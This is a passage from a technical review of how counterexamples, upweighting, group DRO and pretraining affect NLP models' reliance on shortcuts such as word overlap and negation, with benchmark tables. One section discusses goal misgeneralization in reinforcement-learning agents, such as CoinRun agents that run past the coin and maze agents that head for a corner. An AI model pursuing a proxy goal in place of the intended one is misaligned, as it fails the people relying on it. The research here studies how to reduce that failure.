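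Their most effective method took a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and made it the premise of a new pair. The new hypothesis swapped the subject and object, giving "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the pair was labeled neutral. A program generated the pairs, so some sentences were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage") and some labels were wrong. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller also met the buyer, so the label should be entailment.

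They added these pairs to MNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs, with 15 runs for each number of added pairs. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table gives accuracy on HANS in percent.

| Pairs added | Lexical overlap, contradicts | Lexical overlap, fits | Subsequence, contradicts | Subsequence, fits | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 96 | 5 | 99 | 57 |
| 101 | 46 | 93 | 9 | 99 | 60 |
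| 405 | 71 | 77 | 25 | 84 | 63 |
| 1,215 | 73 | 77 | 23 | 85 | 62 |

Adding 405 new pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI, raised accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs that contradict the shortcut by 43 points. Overall accuracy on HANS rose by only six points, because BERT began to label entailments as non-entailments.

On lexical overlap, the average of the two halves rose from 62% to 75% with 1,215 pairs, so BERT got better at telling entailment from non-entailment. On subsequences, the average rose only from 52% to 54%, and most of the gain on contradicting pairs came from BERT predicting non-entailment more often.

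The pairs that Min and colleagues added also improved accuracy on other constructions. With 1,215 added pairs, accuracy on non-entailed sentences rose from 41% to 89% for those with a prepositional phrase and from 33% to 83% for those with a relative clause. Accuracy on the entailed versions fell by 14 and 10 points, much less than the gains on the non-entailed ones. A model that had memorized the new pairs, or had learned only that subjects and objects don't swap, would not have improved this much on other constructions.

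Passives were again the exception. BERT got 13% of the non-entailed passives right, up from 1%, but its accuracy on the entailed ones dropped from 100% to 67%, so it did worse overall. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not have taught BERT enough about passives for it to learn from a few examples.

Their other methods show how much the choice of examples matters. Shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label didn't help, so disturbing the training data isn't enough. Swapping the subject and object of the hypothesis but keeping the original MNLI premise helped much less, reaching 44% on contradicting lexical-overlap pairs with 1,215 examples. In many of those pairs, the hypothesis probably contains words that the premise lacks. For instance, the premise "There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" lacks the word "contain", which is in the hypothesis,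 so the pair isn't a counterexample to the strict rule.

A set of 405 pairs that mixed swaps with passives, some entailed and some not, gave the highest overall score on HANS, 65%. It did worse than swaps alone on the contradicting lexical-overlap pairs (64% compared with 71%) but preserved more of the entailments (92% compared with 77%). This agrees with the withheld-template finding that counterexamples work better alongside supporting examples that look similar.

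BERT did hardly any better with 1,215 added swaps than with 405. It already got every subject-object swap in HANS right with 405, so it had little left to learn from more pairs of that kind. By McCoy and colleagues' count of MNLI's own pairs, the word-overlap rule would be right for about 76% of full-overlap pairs after adding 405 swaps, and for about 59% after adding 1,215. Making the shortcut considerably less accurate therefore brought almost no further benefit, which suggests that BERT by then needed other kinds of counterexample.

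This bears on the ambiguity in the deletion experiments, where models might have lost useful examples or seen the shortcut succeed more often. With the swaps, BERT largely stopped following the lexical-overlap rule even though the rule was still right about three-quarters of the time. What BERT learned from the examples mattered more than breaking the correlation. But Min and colleagues tested only BERT-base, so their results don't show whether a larger model would need fewer than 405 examples.

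### Putting counterexamples back

Reif and Schwartz deleted every exception that their clustering method had found, then put back 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% or 70% of them and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each version of MNLI, QQP, WANLI and ANLI. With 20% of the exceptions restored, the model regained about half of the accuracy it had lost on exceptions in the test set. Accuracy rose slowly as more were restored, and even at 70% it was below its level with the full training set.

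MNLI has 82,829 exceptions, so 20% is about 16,600 pairs. Those first 16,600 restore roughly as much accuracy as the remaining 66,000 or so. But 16,600 is still more than twenty times the 727 full-overlap counterexamples that Tu and colleagues counted. The curve shows that a model can learn a good deal from a fraction of the exceptions, but it provides little evidence about whether a few hundred are enough.

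One likely reason for the shape is that the exceptions are of different kinds. Some contradict common patterns in simple ways, and a fifth of them may be enough to learn from. Others are of rare kinds, where each additional example helps. Still others may be ambiguous or mislabelled, and more examples like them wouldn't help. Even with the full training set, RoBERTa-large did much worse on the test exceptions than on ordinary pairs.

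Reif and Schwartz conclude that collecting more exceptions is not enough, and that models also need to generalize better from biased data. Their curve supports this for exceptions collected the same way as the rest of the dataset. It doesn't rule out larger gains from counterexamples that target a known weakness, as Min and colleagues' swaps did.

### Why PAWS needs more examples

Tu and colleagues used learning curves to explain why larger models gained so little on PAWS-QQP, even though QQP contains counterexamples too. They fine-tuned pretrained models directly on examples from each challenge set, without MNLI or QQP, and tested them on other examples from the same set. Every model soon reached 100% accuracy on HANS, but accuracy rose slowly on PAWS-QQP, where the models struggled to reach about 90% even with all 11,990 training pairs.

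That is nearly fifty times the 247 counterexamples in QQP. The 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 70%.

Neither training set rewarded the shortcut, so the slow progress on PAWS can't come from the models having to unlearn it. The sentence pairs themselves are hard, because a model has to detect a small difference in a long sentence and work out whether it changes the meaning. For example, one pair consists of the question "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped.

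However, the comparison makes HANS look easier than it is. Its training and test examples share thirty templates, so 11,990 examples provide about 400 for each. The withheld-template experiments show that BERT can score 100% on templates it has seen and still fail on others. PAWS doesn't have a short list of patterns, so a model can't do well on it by learning each pattern.

The explanation could now fit any outcome, because whenever a model fails to improve on a challenge set, one can say its training data had too few counterexamples. The learning curves partly address this objection because they measure, without using QQP, how hard each pattern is to learn. A few hundred counterexamples helped much more on HANS than on PAWS, as one would have expected from the curves alone.

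Deleting 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered BERT-base's score in the multi-task experiment, so those few examples had some effect even on PAWS. Tu and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues' finding that adding a small number of PAWS examples to the training data significantly improves PAWS performance.

So the explanation can still account for why every model does badly on PAWS-QQP, but the evidence there does not yet support it as an explanation of the effect of model size. Larger models would have to need fewer PAWS examples than smaller ones, but Tu and colleagues describe the slow rise as common to all their models. A direct test would add, say, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 PAWS pairs to QQP and fine-tune several sizes of one model on each mixture. If the larger models pulled ahead as the number of pairs grew, a shortage of counterexamples would explain why they have no advantage on ordinary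 QQP. If they never pulled ahead, the explanation would be wrong for this task.

### Moving the coin in CoinRun

A small share of counterexamples can also change what a model learns in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. One example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

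They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When they later placed the coin at random, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Going right is a shortcut, like relying on word overlap, but this training set contained no counterexamples to it.

They next trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced the agents' tendency to ignore the coin, and larger shares reduced it further.

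Agents that ignore the coin still touch it fairly often, because it can lie in their path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it 3.63 percentage points less often, and the trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid hazards. By these figures, an agent that ignored the coin would lose less than 1% of its reward when 2% of the training levels have a randomly placed coin. Yet training on those levels changed the agent's behaviour considerably.

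These agents had no pretraining on other data, so learning from a small share of counterexamples isn't unique to pretrained models. But 2% is far more than the 0.07% of MNLI that McCoy and colleagues counted as contradicting the lexical-overlap rule. Telling a coin from the end of a level is probably also easier than telling one sentence structure from another.

The counterexamples don't have to cover every position either. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and it learned to get coins in the rest of the level too.

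Counterexamples helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The agent's reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the researchers gradually enlarged the region around the corner where the cheese could appear. As the region grew, the agent got better at reaching cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. By then the cheese was often outside the exact corner, so counterexamples weren't scarce. A plausible reason for their weak effect is that heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese, so it lost little by relying on the shortcut.

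### The number or the share?

Adding counterexamples to a fixed dataset raises both their number and their share, so most of these experiments can't show which matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason to think the share matters. In the paper, a level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the shortcut goal perfectly there and still fall short on the intended goal. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and let ε be the largest allowed gap between the agent's average reward when training stops and the best possible average. Total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

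An agent that always pursues the shortcut goal loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at an agent that follows the shortcut everywhere. This argument does not depend on the number of distinguishing levels.

MNLI easily meets a similar condition. A model that got all 261 lexical-overlap counterexamples wrong would lose less than 0.1 points of accuracy, while identical BERT-base models differ by more than a point from run to run. MNLI would still meet the condition with 405 swapped sentences added, yet those sentences changed BERT's behaviour a great deal. The theorem shows only that the wrong outcome is possible. Which outcome occurs also depends on what is easy for the model to learn, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out.

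The analogy with language models is also loose. Fine-tuning minimizes a loss that can be very large for a confident mistake, so a few counterexamples can affect training more than their share of the data suggests. Longer training reduces ε, which fits the finding that BERT-base kept improving on HANS after its MNLI accuracy had levelled off.

Reif and Schwartz's control, training on a random 79% of MNLI, hardly changed RoBERTa-large's score on HANS. That is compatible with the share of counterexamples mattering rather than their number, but removing a fifth of them may be too small a cut to reveal an effect of number. A better test would add the same 405 swapped sentences to 10%, 30% and all of MNLI. Accuracy on HANS should fall as the rest of the training set grows if the share matters, and stay about the same if the number does.

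Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose raising the share of counterexamples during training without designing new levels by hand. An adversary repeatedly selects the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, which are often levels where the shortcut fails. They prove that an agent trained to near-perfection against an ideal adversary can't fall far short of the intended goal on any mixture of the available levels. In their maze experiments, existing methods of this type produced more robust agents than training on randomly sampled levels did, although the agents still sometimes pursued the wrong goal. The approach works only if the adversary can find or generate levels that expose the shortcut and the reward in those levels is correct.

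## Giving existing counterexamples more weight

Upweighting makes existing counterexamples count for more in training, either by repeating them or by multiplying their loss, whereas swapped sentences and template pairs add new ones. It penalizes the model more for getting these examples wrong but adds no new sentence structures, so it can help only if the model still has something to learn from them after ordinary training.

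### How a weight changes the loss

Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all examples. With weights, the average becomes

weighted loss = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ is its weight. In ordinary training every weight is 1, so the 727 full-overlap counterexamples that Tu and colleagues counted have 0.19% of the total weight in MNLI's 392,702 pairs. If each of them gets a weight of 50, they count as 36,350 examples beside the other 391,975, or about 8.5% of the total.

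Counterexamples' share of the loss can be much larger than their share of the weight, because a model that follows the shortcut gets them badly wrong. If the average loss on a counterexample is ten times that on other pairs, the 727 counterexamples contribute 1.8% of the total loss without weighting and 48% with it.

A weight can also be too large. McCoy and colleagues counted about eight pairs that fit the lexical-overlap rule for each of the 261 that contradict it, so a weight of about 8 on the counterexamples gives the two groups equal total weight. At a weight of 50, the counterexamples outweigh the supporting pairs by about six to one, and a model can lower its loss by learning the opposite rule, that full overlap means non-entailment. It would then do well on the half of HANS that contradicts the overlap rule and badly on the other half. Extra weight can also teach the model a narrow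 exception instead of correcting the shortcut, if that exception explains the counterexample, as "not" does for about half of the 261 pairs.

### A second round on forgotten examples

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues upweighted MNLI's exceptions without first identifying a shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT-base for three epochs on all of MNLI, then for three more on only the forgettable examples, at a fifth of the learning rate. The model therefore saw each forgettable example six times and every other example three times. The table gives accuracy in percent for different choices of the second training set.

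| Second training set | Pairs | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4 | 62.9 |
| Forgotten by a small model that ignores word order | 63,390 | 83.1 | 70.5 |
| Forgotten by a small model that reads words in sequence | 46,740 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| Forgotten by BERT-base | 17,748 | 83.0 | 68.9 |
| Forgotten by a model with seven features | about 200,000 | 83.9 | 69.5 |
| Random | 63,390 | 84.3 | 63.6 |

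Three more epochs on random pairs added less than a point on HANS, so extra training alone doesn't explain the 7.6-point gain from the best forgettable set. BERT-base had already trained on every pair in that set, so it could still learn more from them after its first three epochs.

BERT-base gained less from its own forgettable examples than from a small model's, probably because its own set has fewer clear exceptions. The size of the set doesn't explain the difference, because a random sample of the same number (17,748) of the word-order-blind model's forgettable examples still worked significantly better.

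The forgettable examples are also poor training data by themselves. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh BERT-base on only its own 17,748 forgettable examples, it scored 49.6% on MNLI and 37.9% on HANS. A model fine-tuned on the same number of random pairs scored 74.7% and 50.8%. The forgettable examples help a model that has already learned the task from ordinary examples.

Part of the improvement on HANS came from a shift in BERT's boundary between the labels. Before the second round, BERT-base usually gave entailment a higher probability when it was correct, but it gave high probabilities to nearly all the HANS pairs, so separating the two kinds of pair required a very high cut-off. After the second round, the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 worked best. BERT-base therefore already had some of the relevant information, and the upweighted examples lowered the probabilities it gave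 to entailment.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also tried larger models and XLNet, another pretrained language model. XLNet-large's score on HANS rose from 76.1% to 83.1%, about the same gain as BERT-base's, although XLNet-large started 13 points higher. The table below covers two other tests, PAWS-QQP and FEVER-Symmetric. FEVER-Symmetric tests whether models can decide if evidence supports a claim, and it is designed so that models do poorly if they judge the claim by its wording and ignore the evidence.

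| Model | PAWS-QQP before | PAWS-QQP after | FEVER-Symmetric before | FEVER-Symmetric after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.5 | 48.8 | 57.7 | 61.0 |
| BERT-large | 36.0 | 54.4 | 59.7 | 67.8 |
| XLNet-base | 37.1 | 55.2 | 63.9 | 67.8 |
| XLNet-large | 48.4 | 65.2 | 68.8 | 75.3 |

Despite large gains, every PAWS-QQP score is still below the roughly 72% that a model would get by never answering "paraphrase". A model that just answered "paraphrase" less often would also improve. Accuracy on ordinary QQP questions fell by 1.4 to 2.9 points. The FEVER results are more convincing because ordinary accuracy stayed within about a point of its previous level.

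On FEVER-Symmetric, the large version gained more than the base version in both families. BERT-large gained 8.1 points and BERT-base 3.3, while XLNet-large gained 6.5 and XLNet-base 3.9. These results fit better with larger models learning more from the same counterexamples than with larger models doing better because pretraining had given them a preference for the intended rule. Such a preference should have left them less to gain from extra weight on counterexamples. However, the test has only 717 examples, so differences of two or three points could be noise.

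The second round helped only against shortcuts that the chosen examples contradict. Using the word-order-blind model's forgettable examples did not improve BERT-base's accuracy on Adversarial NLI or on a hard subset of MNLI that excludes pairs whose label a model can guess from the hypothesis alone. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead used examples forgotten by a small model that saw only the hypothesis, accuracy on the hard subset rose from 76.5% to 78.0%.

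### The negation shortcut

Much of the research on upweighting studies a different shortcut in MNLI. Crowdworkers who had to write a contradiction often negated the premise, so words such as "never" and "nothing" became a sign of contradiction. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) divides 206,175 training pairs from MNLI into six groups, according to the label and whether the pair has one of four negation words (nobody, no, never and nothing). *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) lists the size of each group.

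| Label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| Entailment | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| Neutral | 66,630 | 1,992 |

The counterexamples are the 3,513 entailment and neutral pairs with a negation word. They make up 1.7% of the training set, and pairs that fit the shortcut outnumber them by about three to one, compared with eight to one for lexical overlap. These counterexamples are therefore much more common than the ones that matter for HANS. The usual measure here is worst-group accuracy, a model's test accuracy on whichever of the six groups it does worst on.

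An obvious way to upweight counterexamples is to give all six groups the same total weight. Each entailment pair with a negation word then counts about 23 times as much as in ordinary training. But a fixed weight can be too high or too low, because some groups are harder to learn than others.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, adjusts the weights as training goes on. Its aim is to make the highest of the six average losses as low as possible:

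minimize over the model's parameters: the maximum, over groups g, of the average loss in group g

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. After each batch, it raises the weights of groups with high loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model using the new weights. The rescaling reduces the influence of groups that the model has learned well. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), some set of fixed weights would lead to the same solution. They also show with a small example that when the loss is not convex, as in neural networks, such weights may not exist.

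They compared the three methods on BERT. For each, they tried several settings and kept the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal weight for each group | 81.2 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 11 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Weighting the groups equally didn't help. It lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error, but Izmailov and colleagues later found a larger drop, from 67.5% to 62.0%. Sagawa and colleagues think that equal weighting gave the rare groups too much weight and the others too little. The same weighting worked well on two image datasets, so the method doesn't always fail.

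Group DRO needs a group label for each training example, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut. *Just Train Twice* (2021) avoids this requirement for the training set. It first trains a model in the ordinary way, with measures to limit overfitting. It then trains a second model and upweights the examples that the first one misclassified, treating them as what *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) calls "inferred minority group samples". Choosing settings such as the size of the weight may still require some group labels in a much smaller validation set.

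The method resembles Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' second round, which *Just Train Twice* names as closely related work. The main differences are that the second model trains on the whole dataset, with the first model's errors upweighted, and that an example counts as an exception only if the first model gets it wrong when its training stops. That training must stop early enough for the first model to still make useful mistakes. BERT, trained until its loss stopped falling, classified 99.9% of MNLI's training pairs correctly, which would leave almost no errors to upweight.

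### When a model fits every example

That near-perfect training accuracy makes upweighting less effective in general. A weight multiplies the loss on an example, and a model that closely fits all its training examples has almost no loss on any of them. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001, and a weight of 50 raises it only to 0.05.

Sagawa and colleagues saw this happen with group DRO. When they trained BERT until its loss stopped falling, group DRO and ordinary training both got at least 99% of the worst training group right, but group DRO reached only 66.4% on the worst test group and ordinary training 65.7%. Group DRO helped only when they stopped after a few epochs. Its accuracy was then lower on the worst training group, at 83.3%, but higher on the worst test group, at 77.7%. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent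 Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) also notes that group DRO can overfit small groups and needs strong regularization. Regularization is any measure that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, such as stopping early or penalizing large parameters.

A large model can therefore fit the upweighted counterexamples by memorizing them individually while applying the shortcut to everything else. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested whether larger models are more prone to this by training image classifiers of different sizes, always giving each group equal total weight.

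One task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where very few of the blond people are men. The smallest network had an error of 25.6% on the worst test group. As the network grew, its training error fell to zero, but its error on the worst test group rose above 60%. The other task was to tell water birds from land birds when the background usually matches the bird. Error on the worst test group rose from 26.6% for a small model to at least 42.4% for models large enough to fit every training example. Average error fell as the models grew in both tasks.

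### Why memorizing can favour the shortcut

A model that can memorize could follow the intended rule and memorize the examples that rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorizing the fewest examples, and that this is often the shortcut.

They tested the idea on a synthetic dataset of 3,000 points. Each point has 100 noisy measurements of its correct label and 100 much cleaner measurements of a second attribute, the shortcut, which matches the label for all but 300 points. At the noise level they chose, averaging the 100 label measurements still gives the wrong label for about 16% of points, while the shortcut's measurements identify its value nearly every time. A model that follows the intended rule must therefore memorize about 480 points, compared with 300 for a model that follows the shortcut.

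Large models did follow the shortcut here. Their error on the worst group levelled off at about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When half the points contradicted the shortcut, a model that followed it would have had to memorize 1,500 points, and the largest models did better than all the small ones. Large models also did best when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut's measurements with noise.

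They proved a version of this argument for a linear classifier with many extra noise features, which it can use to memorize individual points. When many settings of the parameters fit the training data perfectly, training on this kind of loss tends towards the setting with the smallest sum of squared parameters, and memorizing a point adds to that sum. With n training points, of which m contradict the shortcut, they show that

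- some classifier that uses the shortcut has a sum of at most a + b·m
- every classifier that uses only the intended feature has a sum of at least c·n

where a, b and c are positive numbers that don't depend on m or n. If m is small enough compared with n, the shortcut wins. Weights make no difference to this outcome, because the solution with the smallest sum is the same whether or not the counterexamples have extra weight.

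Deleting supporting examples does change the outcome, because it lowers n and so reduces the number of points that a model following the intended rule would have to memorize. Weighting also balances the groups, but it doesn't reduce that number. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the celebrity photographs. A large network trained on these had an error of 15.1% on the worst group, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained on all the data with weights. The same procedure on MNLI's negation groups would leave 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs.

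### Larger pretrained models

These results seem to conflict with the higher HANS scores of larger language models. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) tested image and language models of different sizes under ordinary training, without weighting examples or using group labels. They found that, with or without pretraining, increasing model size did not reduce worst-group accuracy and sometimes improved it. Larger pretrained models did consistently better on MNLI and on the bird photographs.

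The training objective explains part of the difference. Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models do worse on the worst group when the minority groups have extra weight. Under ordinary training, their small models also did badly on that group, so larger models could hardly do worse. The extra weight helped small models because they couldn't memorize the counterexamples and had to learn a rule that covered them. More recent theory gives a reason why ordinary training leaves shortcuts in place. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025), which studies regression rather than language models, proves a trade-off between reliance on a shortcut and test loss, so some reliance can improve accuracy on data like the training set.

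The two studies also enlarged their models in different ways. For the bird photographs, Sagawa and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed and added up to 10,000 random combinations of its outputs. These combinations give the classifier more room to memorize but no better information about birds. A larger pretrained language model also has more room to memorize, but it usually represents sentences better.

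Better representations reduce how much a model has to memorize when it uses the intended rule. In MNLI, 261 of the 2,419 full-overlap pairs contradict the lexical-overlap rule, so a model using that shortcut would have to memorize those 261. A model that instead worked out who did what to whom, and was right in 85% of the pairs, would have to memorize about 360, more than with the shortcut. At 95% it would have to memorize only about 120. The shortcut and the intended rule require equal memorization at about 89%. These accuracies are invented, and fine-tuned BERT is not a linear classifier, but by the same reasoning greater size could make a model more robust when it comes with better pretraining and less robust when it doesn't. A better model would also need fewer counterexamples, as Tu and colleagues' explanation requires.

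Izmailov and colleagues' results for ordinary training on the negation groups fit this account. The last row is a BERT-base model without pretraining.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.3 | 66.1 |
| BERT-large | 84.6 | 70.6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 88.9 | 80.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 90.2 | 81.2 |
| BERT-base from scratch | 59.1 | 26.0 |

Pretraining added 40 points to BERT-base's worst-group accuracy, and moving from BERT-base to DeBERTa-base added 14. Increasing model size added much less. BERT gained 4.5 points, about twice its gain in average accuracy. DeBERTa gained 0.8 points, less than its 1.3-point gain in average accuracy, so DeBERTa-large was no more robust to negation than expected from its better overall accuracy. Even without group labels or weights, DeBERTa-base did better on the worst group than BERT did with group DRO.

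Regularization is the other possible way to reconcile the findings, but its effect on language models depends on the type of regularization. Strong penalties on large parameters greatly helped group DRO on the image datasets. On MNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that such penalties either didn't help BERT or made it worse. Izmailov and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy under ordinary training fell from 66.1% with no penalty to 43.0% with a strong one. Only early stopping helped, and only when combined with group DRO.

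This advice to stop early conflicts with Tu and colleagues' results on HANS, where BERT-base kept improving until about the tenth epoch. The difference probably comes from how much weight the counterexamples get. In ordinary training they have so little influence that a model needs many epochs to learn from them. Group DRO gives them much more influence from the start, so the model learns what it can from them sooner, and with further training it mostly memorizes the rest. The number of counterexamples may matter too. For the negation shortcut, which has several thousand, Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training gave about the same worst-group accuracy with early stopping (66.0%) as without it (65.7%).

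### Memorizing and generalizing at once

In Tu and colleagues' experiment, BERT-base's accuracy on held-out MNLI counterexamples rose until around epoch 10, so it was learning something from the training counterexamples, or from the rest of MNLI, that applied to new pairs. This is good evidence against pure memorization, which would lower the training loss on counterexamples without improving accuracy on similar held-out pairs. The result is less informative about full-overlap pairs, because these counterexamples needed only 80% overlap.

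The training loss on counterexamples kept falling for at least five epochs after held-out accuracy had levelled off, so BERT was probably memorizing by then. Sagawa and colleagues' results on negation also suggest a mixture of memorization and generalization. Ordinary BERT got 99.9% of the pairs in the worst training group right but only 65.7% in the worst test group, a gap of 34 points, compared with 17 points on average. Much of what BERT learned about that group was therefore specific to the training pairs, even though pretraining had made it far better than a model trained from scratch.

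Izmailov and colleagues tested where in the network upweighting has its effect. They took BERT-base models trained in different ways and replaced the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a pair into a label. They trained the new layer on held-out pairs, with equal numbers from all six groups, and left the rest of the network unchanged. If group DRO had taught BERT to represent sentences better, the models trained with it should have kept their lead after this step.

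| Training | Worst group, original final layer | Worst group, new final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.5 | 72.6 |
| Equal weight for each group | 62.0 | 71.6 |
| Group DRO, trained to the end | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 73.5 | 73.3 |

With a new final layer, all four models were within two points of each other. Ordinary training had already produced nearly all the information that group DRO relied on, and group DRO mainly changed how the final layer used it. The model with equal group weights gained almost 10 points, so it already contained the necessary information, but its original final layer used it poorly.

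The new final layer learned from counterexamples that the original training set lacked, since the held-out data had at least 613 pairs from each group. But a model can't learn much about sentence meaning from retraining one layer on a few thousand pairs. Together with the change of cut-off in Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' experiment, this supports McCoy and colleagues' suspicion that BERT has learned more than it uses. Extra weight on counterexamples seems mostly to make a model use what it has already learned, which depends heavily on pretraining. However, the negation shortcut may be an easy case. Ignoring a word like "never" when it doesn't matter is different from working out the structure of a passive sentence, and Izmailov and colleagues did not test HANS.

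### Debiasing without counterexamples

Upweighting requires counterexamples in the training set. Reif and Schwartz tested two related methods on RoBERTa-large, using the versions of MNLI and QQP from which they had deleted every exception found by clustering.

The first method, self-debiasing, trains a copy of the model on a small sample (2,000 examples for MNLI) so that it learns only the easiest patterns. The main model then trains with less weight on the examples that the copy finds easy, which gives the rest relatively more weight. The second method keeps only the one-third of training examples on which the model's confidence in the correct label varied most from epoch to epoch. The table gives accuracy on the exceptions in each test set.

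| Training | MNLI exceptions | QQP exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| No exceptions, with self-debiasing | 50.7 | 33.1 |
| No exceptions, with filtering | 51.4 | 32.5 |
| Full training set | 71.9 | 73.5 |

Self-debiasing recovered 0.2 of the 21.4 points that RoBERTa-large had lost on MNLI, and filtering recovered 0.9. Both gains were within the variation between runs. On QQP, neither method recovered more than 1.8 of the 42.2 points lost.

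Self-debiasing and filtering rely on some of the harder examples in a training set contradicting its shortcuts. In these training sets, every cluster had a single label, so the hard examples fit their cluster's pattern just as the easy ones did. Giving the hard examples more weight could not make the pattern less reliable.

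## Why pretrained models may need fewer counterexamples

BERT's internal representations contain more grammatical information than its HANS scores suggest. A classifier trained on them can recover who did what to whom with over 90% accuracy. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two things determine whether a model relies on a shortcut like word overlap or uses a more reliable feature. One is how easily the model can detect the reliable feature compared with the shortcut, and the other is how much of the fine-tuning data contradicts the shortcut. If pretraining makes the reliable feature easier to detect, a pretrained model should need fewer counterexamples, as Tu and colleagues' explanation requires.

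### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

A feature here is a yes-or-no property of a sentence, such as whether it contains "not" or whether its verb agrees with its subject. The feature's extractability is how easily a classifier can learn to detect it from a pretrained model's internal representation.

Accuracy is a poor measure of extractability, because a classifier with enough training examples can learn almost any labelling. Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), compared a classifier that identified parts of speech with one that reproduced tags assigned to words at random. The random-tag classifier was more accurate (96.3% compared with 93.7%), but it needed more examples. Their measure, minimum description length (MDL), takes this into account and is lower for features that are easier to extract. The MDL was about 173,000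 bits for the parts of speech and 302,000 for the random tags.

MDL is the length of a message. Suppose a sender has a list of sentences with their labels, and a receiver has only the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. With two possible labels, each label in the first block costs one bit. Sender and receiver then train identical classifiers on that block and use the predictions to shorten the next part of the message. They retrain on everything sent so far before each new block. The total is

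MDL = n₁ + the sum of −log₂ p over all later examples

where n₁ is the number of examples in the first block and p is the probability that the current classifier gives to the correct label. A label costs about 0.01 bits if p is 0.99, one bit if p is 0.5, and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1. A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples therefore has a short message, because nearly all the later labels are cheap.

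Lovering and colleagues used blocks that roughly doubled in size, starting at 0.1% of the data. They let training change all the model's parameters, so their version measures how quickly the whole pretrained model can learn to detect a feature. They then compared the two competing features:

relative extractability = MDL of the shortcut ÷ MDL of the intended feature

A value above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut.

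### Number sequences and English grammar

The researchers first tested the idea on a small network without pretraining, which classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of a 2. Half of the 200,000 training sequences had both the shortcut and the intended feature, and the other half had neither. They then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but lacked the intended feature.

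When the intended feature was whether the sequence contained a 1, its relative extractability was about 1.26, and the network made no errors even when only 0.1% of the data, or 200 sequences, were counterexamples. When the intended feature was whether the first number equalled the last, its relative extractability was about 0.001, and the network kept using the shortcut even when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

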